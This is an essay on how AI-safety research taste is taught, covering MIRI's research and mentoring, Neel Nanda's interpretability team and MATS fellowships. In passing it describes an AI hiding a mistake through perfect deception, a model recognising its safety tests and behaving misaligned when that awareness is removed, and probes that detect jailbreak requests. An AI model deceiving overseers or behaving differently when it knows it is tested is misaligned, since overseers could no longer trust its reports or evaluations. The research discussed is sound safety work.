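The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that spent about two decades on the theory of making smarter-than-human AI safe, and now mostly argues that nobody should build it yet. It struggled because its leading thinkers couldn't find or train people who could do the same work, and took years to tell whether a research direction was any good. MIRI never lost those thinkers, whereas ARC lost Christiano for a time.

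Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its original purpose was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. By the time MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014, its aim was more basic. Yudkowsky thought researchers first had to understand what they were trying to do, and he compared their situation to planning a Moon landing before anyone had discovered Newtonian mechanics or calculus.

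The 2014 agenda, agent foundations, studied idealised reasoners. Real reasoners are smaller than the world they think about and have to reason about themselves, and standard theories handle both poorly. One result was logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted, such as a claim about a distant digit of π. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director, valued it because nobody could write down such a theory a few years earlier, rather than because anyone would use it.

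### The unpublished research

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of work, which grew out of ideas from Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein, according to MIRI's *2018 Update*. The researchers wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that trains nearly all modern AI, that would be transparent from the start. They tested their intuitions by writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell.

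MIRI kept most of the results private, partly because its researchers had found they thought more freely when they didn't have to worry that an idea might help someone build more powerful AI. Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from seeing the work early. He pointed to Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic effects by following an intuition he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed those notes into a few equations that other people could learn. Soares thought MIRI was still at Faraday's stage. He accepted that secrecy would mean less outside criticism and fewer chances to try out possible recruits.

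MIRI had required new researchers to match its research taste extremely closely. It now relaxed that requirement a little, because it believed good engineers could speed up the new work even if they weren't the rare kind of mathematician that agent foundations needed. It ran four-and-a-half-day workshops for programmers, and in the summer of 2018 it took on six interns and 30 summer fellows. Buck Shlegeris, later one of Redwood's leaders, helped with recruiting.

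MIRI aimed to hire ten new research staff over 2018 and 2019. By the time of *2018 in review* (2019), three had joined, and MIRI expected six to eight by the end of 2019.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to new experiments. Many of them, Soares included, still saw some value in the underlying theory, but MIRI changed course when its two leads lost confidence.

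Their control was not complete. Scott Garrabrant took over forecasting MIRI's research progress from Soares in 2018, and he and Vanessa Kosoy each developed a separate mathematical framework that MIRI published in 2020. But the unpublished work was the largest programme, and it is the clearest example in AI safety of research that relied on one or two people's taste and took a very long time to give feedback. By the earlier calculation, a three-year wait is easily long enough to make a vote with colleagues worthwhile. Even after the wait, Soares couldn't say whether the team had executed the idea badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong, and nobody outside could either, because the work was private.

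### Yudkowsky's definition of a peer

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Near the end, he discussed who could take over from him. He described a peer as someone who could have written the list from scratch, unprompted, and said that reading it and agreeing with it does not make someone a core researcher. He had noticed the problems without anyone having to persuade him, and of that ability he wrote "I do not know how to train it into others". He said that he had tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse, and had failed.

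If Yudkowsky is right, ordinary teaching can't produce a successor. Once a mentor has explained the dangers, a student can no longer show that they would have seen them unaided. An organisation can then only search for people who already have the ability, or give candidates an open-ended problem and watch what they do. He thinks hiring proven scientists wouldn't solve this, because many of them earned their reputations in fields where good and bad results are easy to tell apart.

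The definition also makes Yudkowsky's errors hard to correct because, taken strictly, it leaves hardly anyone qualified to correct them. He was sure some of his analysis was mistaken, but he thought finding and fixing the flaws took the same ability as writing the list.

In the top-rated comment below the list, a reader claimed that many other people could have written one like it. Yudkowsky answered with a challenge, *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022). Corrigibility is the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. He was spending an afternoon on roughly 2,000 words of design principles for it, and he invited others to write something better before he published his a day or so later. He also said he didn't believe in such tests, because he would fail many that other people built around what they found easy.

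Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, wrote down 15 principles in about 40 minutes. One was to penalize the AI for each step of reasoning, and another was to place tripwires in parts of its surroundings unrelated to its task. A commenter called this the best list so far. Another reader objected that one principle, giving the AI the final goal of not existing, might encourage it to destroy the world. The next year, someone else spent three hours expanding the list in *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* (2023).

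Paul Christiano declined to write a list because he thought the result would come down to taste, and he took the same view of Yudkowsky's claim about the original list. He instead offered an idea he considered more useful. If a cleaning robot breaks a vase, its owner would rate an honest report fairly well and a clumsy cover-up badly, but would give a perfect cover-up the highest rating because the owner wouldn't notice it. Honesty and perfect deception are therefore both rated well, with a gap between them where clumsy cover-ups are rated badly. Christiano thought researchers should study that gap.

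An open contest couldn't settle who counted as a peer, because the judges would have needed to agree on what made a good list, and that was in dispute. Kulveit showed that someone else could produce a respectable list quickly, though only after reading Yudkowsky's work. Christiano showed that a strong researcher might not produce one because he considered it the wrong thing to make.

### A year of learning to think like Soares

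From September 2022 Soares mentored a small team that grew to six junior researchers. Several of them described the experience in a written conversation, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Thomas Kwa, one of the first three members, said the whole point was to absorb Soares's way of thinking.

The method was to find two conflicting intuitions, one suggesting that something is possible and the other that it isn't, and to work through concrete cases until the conflict went away. In an example Jeremy Gillen gave, he wanted an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant, so he gave it a world model made of linked variables and let it replace parts of the model with more detailed versions. His colleague Peter Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. To do that, it would have to predict its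 own future planning, so the team faced the problems that had led MIRI to logical induction years earlier.

Soares met the team for about four hours a day in one week out of six. Assuming he met them five days that week, this averages more than three hours a week, a fair amount for a busy lead. But the team could then spend five weeks on something he considered a dead end, and Barnett thought they often lost months this way. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said that would be harder for him. He had warned from the start that he had limited time for mentoring.

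Soares also held back most of his detailed ideas because he thought they were close to ones that could make AI more powerful. Barnett suspected that he also kept quiet about the project's aims to see whether the juniors would find good directions by themselves, which would have been something like Yudkowsky's test. Barnett thought that was partly fair but that Soares should have told them. They didn't understand what he wanted until around June 2023, which was too late.

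Kwa recalled that Soares looked distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood, and that the team came to object less. The secrecy also delayed outside criticism. When the team finally talked to Shlegeris, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner.

The team said it had produced no impressive research, and its members disagreed about whether they had learned anything. Gillen said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, although he thought poor communication had roughly halved the project's speed. Barnett felt much better at seeing why a safety proposal would fail. Vivek Hebbar was still excited about a direction he wouldn't have found without Soares. He added that when a problem has no formal statement, one person can have enough feel for it to make progress without being able to pass that feel on to anyone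 else. Kwa never learned how to come up with the conflicting intuitions in the first place.

Kwa's later work suggests that weak recruits weren't the only reason for the poor output. He went through MATS, joined the evaluator METR and became the first author of its 2025 paper on how long a software task AI can complete, according to ML Anthology's *Kwa, Thomas*. Researchers can get clear answers to that question quickly.

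Other people, including Shlegeris, passed through MIRI and became leaders elsewhere. The MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger helped Mark Xu get started in AI safety in 2020, and Xu later worked out ARC's overall plan with Christiano. MIRI could evidently find and develop capable researchers, but they didn't carry on its leads' programme. Nobody seems to have published what became of the 30 fellows of 2018, so we can't give a success rate.

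### Rare or wrong

Yudkowsky takes the lack of a second author as a sign that his ability is rare. It could equally mean that his judgment is wrong in ways peculiar to him, since people rarely arrive at someone else's mistakes independently. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody else writes the list if he is right, and a 95 per cent chance if he is badly wrong. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would then put the chance that he is right at 0.90/(0.90 + 0.95), or about 49 per cent, so the lack of a second author is almost no evidence either way. Others may also have known much of what is on the list and not written it up, which Yudkowsky partly allows for.

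The best evidence would be forecasts that both sides record before the result is known. Many of Yudkowsky's claims are about AI that could kill everyone, and those will be settled too late to help. But his view also implies that particular safety techniques will fail in particular ways, and researchers can test some of those predictions on existing models.

An easier test is possible with MIRI's former trainees. Barnett says he can now predict why a proposal will fail. Someone could give him and Gillen twenty untested proposals, ask which would fail and how, and ask equally experienced researchers from other programmes the same questions. If the trainees did clearly better, Soares would have passed on real judgment. He would have passed on only an outlook if they agreed with each other but predicted no better than the others, since the experts who confidently misjudged published experiments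 also shared an outlook.

There is also a little evidence of a third kind, independent rediscovery. Kwa joined MIRI partly because Soares might understand dangers that everyone else neglected, and then found that ARC was already thinking about them. This is some evidence that the dangers are real and that people other than MIRI's leads can see them. It isn't strong evidence, because Christiano and Yudkowsky had been reading and answering each other for years. Gillen's return to the problems behind logical induction is weaker evidence still, because he was working under Soares at the time.

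From the record so far, MIRI's leads seem to have noticed some real problems early, which others could then learn to see. There is much less evidence that the leads were good at judging which research would solve those problems, and the largest project they based on that judgment failed by their own standard.

### Do researchers add up?

In 2023 Soares offered a general explanation of why adding people had helped so little. He said that alignment researchers don't "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. His argument seems to need these premises:

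1. The range of possible approaches is enormous.
2. Most people can't make progress on the problem without an intuition to guide them.
3. People with a promising intuition are rare, and their intuitions differ widely.
4. A new visionary will therefore usually start a new programme instead of speeding up an old one.
5. Helpers who share a visionary's outlook, together with good support staff, might double that person's pace but not do much more.
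6. Each programme needs many years of work that has to happen in sequence.

So recruiting more visionaries does little to bring a solution closer. Soares gave Yudkowsky, Christiano, Kosoy, John Wentworth and Adam Shimi as examples, and thought none of them sped up the others. Hubinger had helped Shimi get started too, so even a researcher MIRI had mentored went his own way. Soares had also tried several ways to get people capable of leading research to work in the same direction, but none had worked. He thought pursuing a variety of directions was slow but not unhealthy.

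If he is right, a lab with one lead and a few helpers is close to the best unit available, and a second visionary would add little. This agrees with what small labs told MATS in 2024, that they wanted many Iterators and hardly any Connectors. If he is right, such a lab also can't replace its lead from within.

The sixth premise carries most of the weight. To illustrate it, Soares imagined that every visionary would succeed after exactly 30 years, so that extra visionaries would save no time at all. A reader replied that the time is surely random. If success is equally likely in every year and takes 30 years on average, then *n* independent visionaries can expect the first success after 30/*n* years, just as if they had stacked perfectly. Another pointed out that Soares's worry returns if every path needs some minimum time *m*. The expected wait is then

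*m* + (30 − *m*)/*n*

| Minimum time for any path | One visionary | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 6 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 years | 30 years | 14 years | 11 years |
| 20 years | 30 years | 22 years | 20.5 years |
| 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |

One visionary whose helpers double the pace would need 15 years. Five unaided visionaries would be faster only if the minimum is below about 11 years. Nobody knows the minimum, so the model mainly shows what the two sides would have to argue about.

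It also assumes that every path eventually works. Several readers thought that most paths fail and that nobody can tell in advance which ones will. If each has a one in ten chance of working, five independent attempts give a 41 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and twenty give 88 per cent. On this view, assistants can't make a failing path work, so the money for a lead's sixth assistant would do more good paying for another lead.

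Other replies questioned whether the failure to stack comes from the problem itself. University researchers have to build on earlier work because journals won't publish a slightly more elegant reinvention, whereas alignment researchers who write for online forums can win praise for reinventing things. One reader added that Soares's failed attempts are weak evidence, since good researchers are often inexperienced managers and should expect to fail at coordination several times. Newcomers also save time by reading about paths that others have tried, even if they then choose a different one.

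ARC is the best counterexample in the cases so far, because it could divide up its work once it had the sampling standard. That fits Soares's own story about Faraday and Maxwell, in which people with different intuitions can work on the same problem after someone has stated it clearly. Work may not stack before that stage, and MIRI never got its main project that far.

### From training researchers to persuading the public

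MIRI focused mainly on technical research until about 2022. It then turned to warning people about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and working out how governments could stop its development. Soares gave one reason in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, where he argued that most research that helps people direct AI probably also makes it more powerful.

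In September 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. By that December, MIRI had about seven people working on communication, including the two of them, and a separate governance team (MIRI, 2025). It still supported a small amount of alignment research. It was spending about $7.1 million a year. It tried to raise $6 million but received $3.4 million, nearly half of it from one fund that matched other donations.

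Yudkowsky and Soares remain MIRI's public face. In October 2026, Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares, now MIRI's president, thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left. But the new work is easier to hand on, because a colleague who writes a treaty proposal must understand why the two men fear superintelligence but doesn't have to be able to reach that conclusion unprompted. MIRI's researchers have testified before or briefed several governments and the United Nations. In autumn 2026, MIRI published a statement on the danger of extinction, which Aaron Scher of the governance team wrote and Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed.

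## Neel Nanda's team and the attempt to teach taste

In 2025 Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind cut back its work on a method it had spent most of the previous year on, and by December it had also dropped the larger aim behind that work. Nanda has mentored about 60 junior researchers and has a detailed theory of how people acquire research taste.

Nanda joined DeepMind expecting to do his own research, but the team's lead stepped down a few months later and he took over. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2025, he was 26, had worked in the field for about four years and led a team of about eight. He attributed his rise mostly to luck, since people who join a small, fast-growing field soon become some of its most experienced members.

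### A method that lost to a simpler one

The method was the sparse autoencoder. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, its activations. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d*ᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly that direction is present. On any given text, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is zero for nearly all directions. Researchers hoped that each direction would match a concept people could recognise, such as a language or an emotion, so that they could tell what a model was representing.

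For much of 2024 the team tried to make the sum closer to *x* without using more entries. Nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year. The team made progress when it began asking what autoencoders could do that simpler tools couldn't.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. The simple baseline was a linear probe, which learns a weight for each number in *x* and adds up the weighted numbers to get a score. The autoencoder-based probe could use only a few dictionary entries. The team expected this restriction to help with unfamiliar requests, because it gives the probe less opportunity to learn accidental features of its training data.

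The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Many of the harmful requests contained jailbreaks, wordings that trick a model into complying. The jailbreaks in the test set differed from those in the training set. The researchers also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

The linear probe's score, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A probe using one dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training set. A probe using about 20 did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

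A further test helped to explain why. If a linear probe with weights *w* reads the autoencoder's sum instead of the original activations, its score is

*w* · *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) (*w* · *d*ᵢ)

so it can use every entry at once. It still scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar requests than a probe on the original activations. The limit of 20 entries therefore wasn't the only problem, and the autoencoder was also discarding relevant information.

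The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the training data. An entry that responded to question marks revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed such giveaways before the final comparison. This probably helped the linear probe too, so the result slightly understates what the autoencoders contributed.

Smith and colleagues found this result disheartening but not enough to justify changing direction. They also relied on negative results from elsewhere, including a broader test by two fellows Nanda was supervising through MATS. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found no consistent advantage for autoencoders over simpler probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The fellows admitted in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they had wanted autoencoders to win, but that each promising gain vanished once they found a strong enough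 baseline. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both studies, so the two results are less independent than they look.

Later work has mostly supported the decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading kinds recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Low reconstruction error, the target for much of 2024, therefore appears to be weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right concepts. In *Position* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues defend using autoencoders more narrowly, to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Nanda's team had kept them for that purpose. Even there the advantage is uncertain, because Kantamneni and colleagues found the flaws in their datasets about as well with simpler tools.

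### How fast the team turned, and who decided

Nanda had been growing more pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering models since mid-2024, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. His team cut back its autoencoder work about nine months later, in March 2025. By the time Rob Wiblin interviewed him that July, he had stopped hoping for a complete explanation of a model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* publicly announced the new approach in December, about eighteen months after his first doubts.

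That is not obviously faster than Redwood, which took about a year to recognise its mistake about interpretability. Both groups worked for months without a test that could count against their method, then moved quickly once they had one.

The decision seems to have belonged to the team as much as to Nanda. Eight researchers signed the report in March, with Smith and Rajamanoharan as lead authors and Nanda last. The December announcement was also written on behalf of the team, whose members disagreed over how much research should follow curiosity instead of practical goals. In it, they thank Rohin Shah, Nanda's manager, for being right about many of the points "well before we were", and credit Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and others with making them earlier. Nobody has described the discussions. Nanda may have settled the matter, but there is no sign that he had to overrule anyone. His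 colleagues and fellows produced much of the evidence.

The acknowledgement to Shah also suggests that the team might have saved months by testing the later view sooner. Shah, a senior colleague with whom Nanda had "many long discussions", already held much of that view.

### Rules that partly replace taste

The team now starts with a problem that matters for safety and picks a measurable task on today's models as a proxy. Its favourite example comes from Anthropic, whose tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model was recognising the tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts from ordinary users, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Autoencoders did no better than this subtraction.

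Nanda's team also aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and it advises others to extend a failing exploration at most once. In the earlier comparison between a lead and a vote of three equally able judges, the vote was worth the extra time only if a bad project wasted more than about 21 working days. Two weeks plus a two-week extension is 20 working days, so a team that keeps to this rule can let one person choose most projects without losing much when that person is wrong.

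The rule works only if two weeks is long enough to recognise a good idea. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that demanding practical benefits steers people away from the most important discoveries. The team concedes that this might be true, but replies that many researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work, so the next person should probably move towards practical work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects instead that if research is judged by whether it beats simple methods, work that produced understanding will be dropped in favour of whatever wins.

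Another commenter, who had doubted this kind of interpretability for years, blamed the field's long commitment to it partly on "genius worship" of Chris Olah, who had hired Nanda at Anthropic. If that is right, one person's taste can set the direction of many separate teams, and their agreement is weak evidence that the direction is good. But the commenter gives no evidence for this explanation, and a new method with impressive early results would have attracted people anyway.

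The team thinks open-ended exploration needs more taste than work on a measurable task, and advises people to switch to measurable tasks if their explorations keep failing. It makes an exception for a five-person group under Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, which follows its curiosity and uses practical tasks mainly to check its findings at the end. Frequent tests on a measurable task can make up for some lack of taste and give a researcher more chances to acquire it.

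### Why taste is slow to learn

Nanda compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network, which starts out poor and improves with data. Each decision followed by a result is one training example. The problem, Nanda told 80,000 Hours, is that some results take a long time.

| What the researcher has to get right | Usual wait for feedback |
|---|---|
| Code | Minutes to hours |
| The design of an experiment | Days to weeks |
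| A direction within a project | Weeks, perhaps months |
| The choice of project | Months |

Someone who picks correctly 60 per cent of the time needs about 100 decisions to be reasonably sure of doing better than a coin toss, because the standard error of a success rate near one half is 0.5/√*n*, or five percentage points when *n* is 100. Making that many decisions takes five months at one experiment per working day, but 50 years at two projects a year. Researchers therefore can't tell from their own successes and failures alone whether their strategic taste is any good, unless it is very good or very bad.

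Nanda's main remedy is a mentor, who can immediately tell a researcher what might take a year to learn from experience. He advises people to predict the mentor's answer and reasons before asking a question, and to study the cases where they were wrong. He suggests they then paraphrase the mentor's reasoning and ask what they missed.

In a hypothetical example, a fellow has built a probe that catches 95 per cent of a model's lies and is deciding what to do next. Her mentor asks to see the 20 highest-scoring examples, rather than suggesting a second model as she expected, because a probe that good may have found something trivial, like the question marks in the harmful-request data. She learns to look for the dull explanation first, a habit she can use in every later project. If each weekly meeting settles six such questions, she has 72 chances to learn in twelve weeks.

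But this exercise teaches a fellow to agree with the mentor, who may be wrong. Someone who had learned to predict Nanda perfectly in early 2024 would probably have learned to care about the reconstruction error of autoencoders. Nanda also recommends writing down a forecast before each experiment and then working out why it was right or wrong. This tests the fellow's judgment against results instead of the mentor's opinion, but the fellow again has to wait a long time for feedback. The most informative record would include both the fellow's and the mentor's forecasts, so they could see who was right when they disagreed.

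Nanda advises beginners not to worry about taste. He says they should first learn to code, run experiments and interpret results, where feedback is quick, and rely on someone else's judgment about what to work on.

### How the fellowship works

Nanda teaches mainly through MATS, where he runs his own stream of fellows.

1. Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they learned.
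2. About 32 of them enter a paid five-week trial online. For three weeks they study and try small projects part-time, and for the last two they work full-time in pairs on a research sprint.
3. Nanda picks about eight, largely on the strength of the sprint.
4. The eight spend 12 weeks doing research in person, again in pairs, with the aim of publishing a paper.
5. Many then stay for another three to twelve months to finish the paper or write a second.

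*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) shows that the next round kept the same five-week trial for about 32 people.

Each pair meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week, so four pairs take six hours of his week. A pair gets about 18 hours in total. This can be enough because the skills that take longest to learn take little time to use. Nanda can point out a flaw in an experiment or say that a project should end in a few minutes, while writing the code takes the fellows all week. He often doesn't read the code. Fellows who stay on partly limit how many he can take, and at one point he had about 16.

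Weekly meetings also limit the time lost to a misunderstanding. A pair in Nanda's stream that misunderstands the goal loses a few days, whereas Nate Soares's team at MIRI, which had five weeks between blocks of meetings, could lose more than a month. The comparison is imperfect because Nanda's fellows also work on questions that experiments can answer, and Soares's team mostly didn't.

By mid-2025 Nanda had mentored about 50 people, of whom seven were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies and two were leading teams at the UK AI Security Institute. One former fellow, Arthur Conmy, runs DeepMind's applied interpretability team under Nanda. Joshua Engels, who co-led the autoencoder study, left his doctorate early to join Nanda's group. Every recent fellow had published a paper at a leading machine learning conference, although five of the eight in the summer of 2025 had arrived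 with little experience in interpretability. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni, across all streams, now work in AI alignment, transparency or security.

### Selection or teaching

These results would look good even if Nanda taught nobody anything. He told 80,000 Hours that he tries to choose people who can already work fairly independently and have decent judgment, and a two-week sprint is a good way to find them. If sprint scores correlated at 0.6 with later success, the top quarter of the trial group would be about one standard deviation ahead of the rest before their first meeting with Nanda. Conmy and Engels, for example, each had several good papers before they came, though both say Nanda still added a fair amount.

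The papers are also poor evidence of learning, because Nanda helps choose the problem, fixes flaws in the design and advises when to change direction. He describes his role as lending fellows his taste while they develop their own, so a good paper after twelve weeks shows that they can do good work with his help. Testing whether they have acquired taste would require looking at projects they later chose without him, and nobody seems to have collected those.

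Better tools are another possible cause. In 2025 Nanda said his fellows had improved strikingly within about six months, and he attributed a good part of that to the language models they used for coding.

Of the people Nanda turned down after the trial in one round, eight to ten turned their sprint projects into papers with his help, and five found other mentors in MATS. The sprint evidently attracts people who can do publishable work, which makes the success of the chosen eight less surprising. But the eight to ten who wrote papers also had Nanda's help, so they aren't an untaught comparison group.

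A lottery among borderline candidates would separate the two explanations. Nanda could admit the four best as usual and draw the other four at random from the next eight. After five rounds, the lottery would have admitted 20 people and turned away 20. Groups of that size could reveal only differences of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more. A year later, both groups could judge pairs of proposals whose results were known to the organisers but not to the participants. Counting papers instead would again confuse the fellows' judgment with their mentors'.

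### What other mentors look for

Ethan Perez, the Anthropic lead known for quick experiments, has published the criteria he uses to assess his collaborators. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70 per cent, most of it for speed of implementation. Driving the project's direction counts for 20 per cent, split evenly between day-to-day choices and the larger question. Clear communication and everything else count for 5 per cent each. He gives execution even more weight with newcomers, because he often sets the direction himself.

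These weights fit a team in which one person supplies most of the taste, but they also fit Nanda's advice to learn the fast skills first, so they don't show that Perez wants his collaborators to stay dependent. By his standard, an excellent collaborator comes to the weekly meeting with better next steps than Perez would have suggested, and he only has to approve them. Like Nanda, he recommends building a mental model of what the mentor would say, but excellence by his standard also requires improving on it. He thinks most people can become good or great by his criteria within 6 to 18 months of deliberate practice, although he met some of them himself only after five years of research.

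Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic give their MATS fellows more freedom at the start. One fellow from early 2026 recalls spending about five of the twelve weeks looking for a project, compared with two at most in most other streams. Turner and Cloud describe meeting each fellow weekly for about 45 minutes and having a team lunch. Former fellows say they learned to form their own opinions about alignment and turn them into testable hypotheses. Another says, "I learned how to make progress when everyone in the room is uncertain."

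This is close to a description of taste, but it comes from a page that recruits new fellows, so unhappy fellows are unlikely to appear there. The fellows' later careers are firmer evidence. Cloud joined as a fellow in 2024, became a co-mentor by the next round and was later a first author of the paper on subliminal learning. Others went to Anthropic and Redwood. Cloud rose so fast that he must have arrived with a good deal of judgment, so he is better evidence of Turner's skill at choosing fellows than of his skill at teaching them.

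### Do scientists inherit judgment?

There is more data on science as a whole. In *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) followed nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics who published between 1960 and 2017. To separate the effect of teaching from that of selection, they grouped mentors who had similar records and reputations and whose students seemed equally promising. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. The students in the comparison had trained before the prize, so its prestige could not have attracted them.

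Students of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely as their matched counterparts to win a prize, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their field. They were also more likely to pioneer their own topics. If 1 per cent of the matched students won a prize, 2 to 4 per cent of the future prizewinners' students would, so even the best mentors would rarely produce another winner.

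The matching removes differences that show up in students' records, but a mentor with excellent judgment may also be better at spotting students whose records don't yet show how good they are. A laureate's recommendation can also help former students win prizes. The study therefore makes it likely that mentors pass something on, but it doesn't show how much of it is taste.

Its last finding, the most relevant to teams built around one lead, is that the students who did best worked on original topics and wrote no more than a small fraction of their papers with their mentor. Good mentors may teach a way of choosing problems that students can apply to a new subject, or the ablest students may be the ones who leave. Either way, a lab that keeps its best people working on the lead's agenda for years gives them little practice at what a successor would need to do. Yudkowsky, who said he didn't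 know how to train his ability into others, was looking for people who could reproduce his own analysis, which is a much narrower skill than doing original work.

### Too few people to teach it

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviews singled out taste as especially hard to cultivate, and also showed that few people are available to teach it. Many organisations had money to hire but too few senior researchers, each of whom could supervise only a limited number of juniors well. They therefore looked for people who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from researchers they trusted.

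Some interviewees said three-month projects were often too short to tell independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision. People hiring the fellows thus face the same difficulty as anyone trying to tell whether a fellow has learned taste or is relying on the mentor's. MATS Research suggests that mentors write a structured evaluation of each fellow that assesses taste separately from speed and communication.

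A shortage of mentors perpetuates itself, because new mentors can come only from the juniors being trained now. If every senior researcher produces two new mentors in three years, the number of mentors triples in that time, a growth rate of about 44 per cent a year. Doubling the number of trainees per mentor would raise the rate to 71 per cent, while halving the training time would raise it to 108 per cent. Finding ways to learn taste faster would therefore help more than giving each mentor a larger group.

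Organisations expected that as AI took over routine experiments, they would value Connectors more and need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Teichman's report summarises impressions, and when a reader asked how well the 2024 interviews had predicted demand, he replied that MATS hadn't formally checked.

Junior researchers have usually acquired taste by running experiments for someone else and seeing which ones fail. If the forecast is right, organisations that hand this work to AI will want more people with good judgment but offer fewer of the jobs in which people have developed it.

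Faster experiments could make up for part of the loss. The fellow from Turner's stream found that getting an answer in half an hour on 32 processors cost about the same as getting it in eight hours on two. Fellows can afford this because MATS now provides each of them with $24,000 of computing. Faster experiments give them much more practice in experimental design, but do much less to help them learn sooner whether a problem was worth choosing.

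## What happens to collaborators when a leading scientist dies

If a lead's judgment is hard to pass on, people who lose their lead should do worse for years afterwards. AI safety organisations can't provide a reliable test of this, because there are few of them and their leads usually choose when to leave. A lead may resign because the research has stalled or the money is running out, in which case the team would have produced less even if the lead had stayed. Other leads leave after a success, when better offers arrive. Comparing a team before and after a resignation therefore mixes the effect of losing the lead with the effect of whatever made the lead leave.

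Sudden deaths rarely have anything to do with how a research programme is going, so economists have used them to measure what scientists, inventors and companies lose when one important person dies.

### The co-authors of 112 eminent scientists

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied medical schools in the United States. They started with 10,349 life scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession, who stood out for their citations, grants, patents or prizes. Between 1979 and 2003, 248 of these scientists died aged 67 or younger while still active in research. The economists used obituaries to exclude 136 whose colleagues could have anticipated the death. The remaining 112 had died at an average age of 57 and had published with 5,267 other medical school faculty.

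For nearly every co-author, the economists found a comparison scientist who had worked with a star who did not die. The two had similar career ages, past output and histories of working with their star. In an invented example, the bereaved co-authors' output grows by 5 per cent after the death, while the comparison scientists' output grows by 14 per cent. The estimated loss is 1 − 1.05/1.14, or about 8 per cent, even though the bereaved co-authors' output rose.

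After a star's death, co-authors' yearly publications fell by 8.2 per cent, with each paper weighted by how often other researchers cite its journal. The loss was still 5.3 per cent without papers written with the star, so co-authors also produced less with other people. It became statistically clear only three or four years after the death, and Azoulay and colleagues found no sign of a recovery. They suggest the delay arose because co-authors took time to use up the star's last ideas and because medical grants usually run for three to five years. The effect disappeared, as it should, when they assigned invented death dates to the comparison scientists.

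The typical co-author had written only one paper with the star, and on average nine years had passed since their last joint paper. Interrupted projects therefore can't explain most of the loss.

### Ideas or influence

A star scientist might help co-authors by giving them ideas, or by steering grants and other opportunities their way. If the star mainly steered opportunities, those resources go to other people after the star's death, and science as a whole may lose little. Co-authors who relied on the star for ideas lose something closer to research taste. Azoulay and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by checking which co-authors lost the most. The percentages below are calculated from their estimates.

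| Co-authors | Their loss | Loss of the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Worked on the topics closest to the star's (top quarter) | 17% | 6% (all others) |
| Star was among the most cited (top quarter) | 11% | 3% (all others) |
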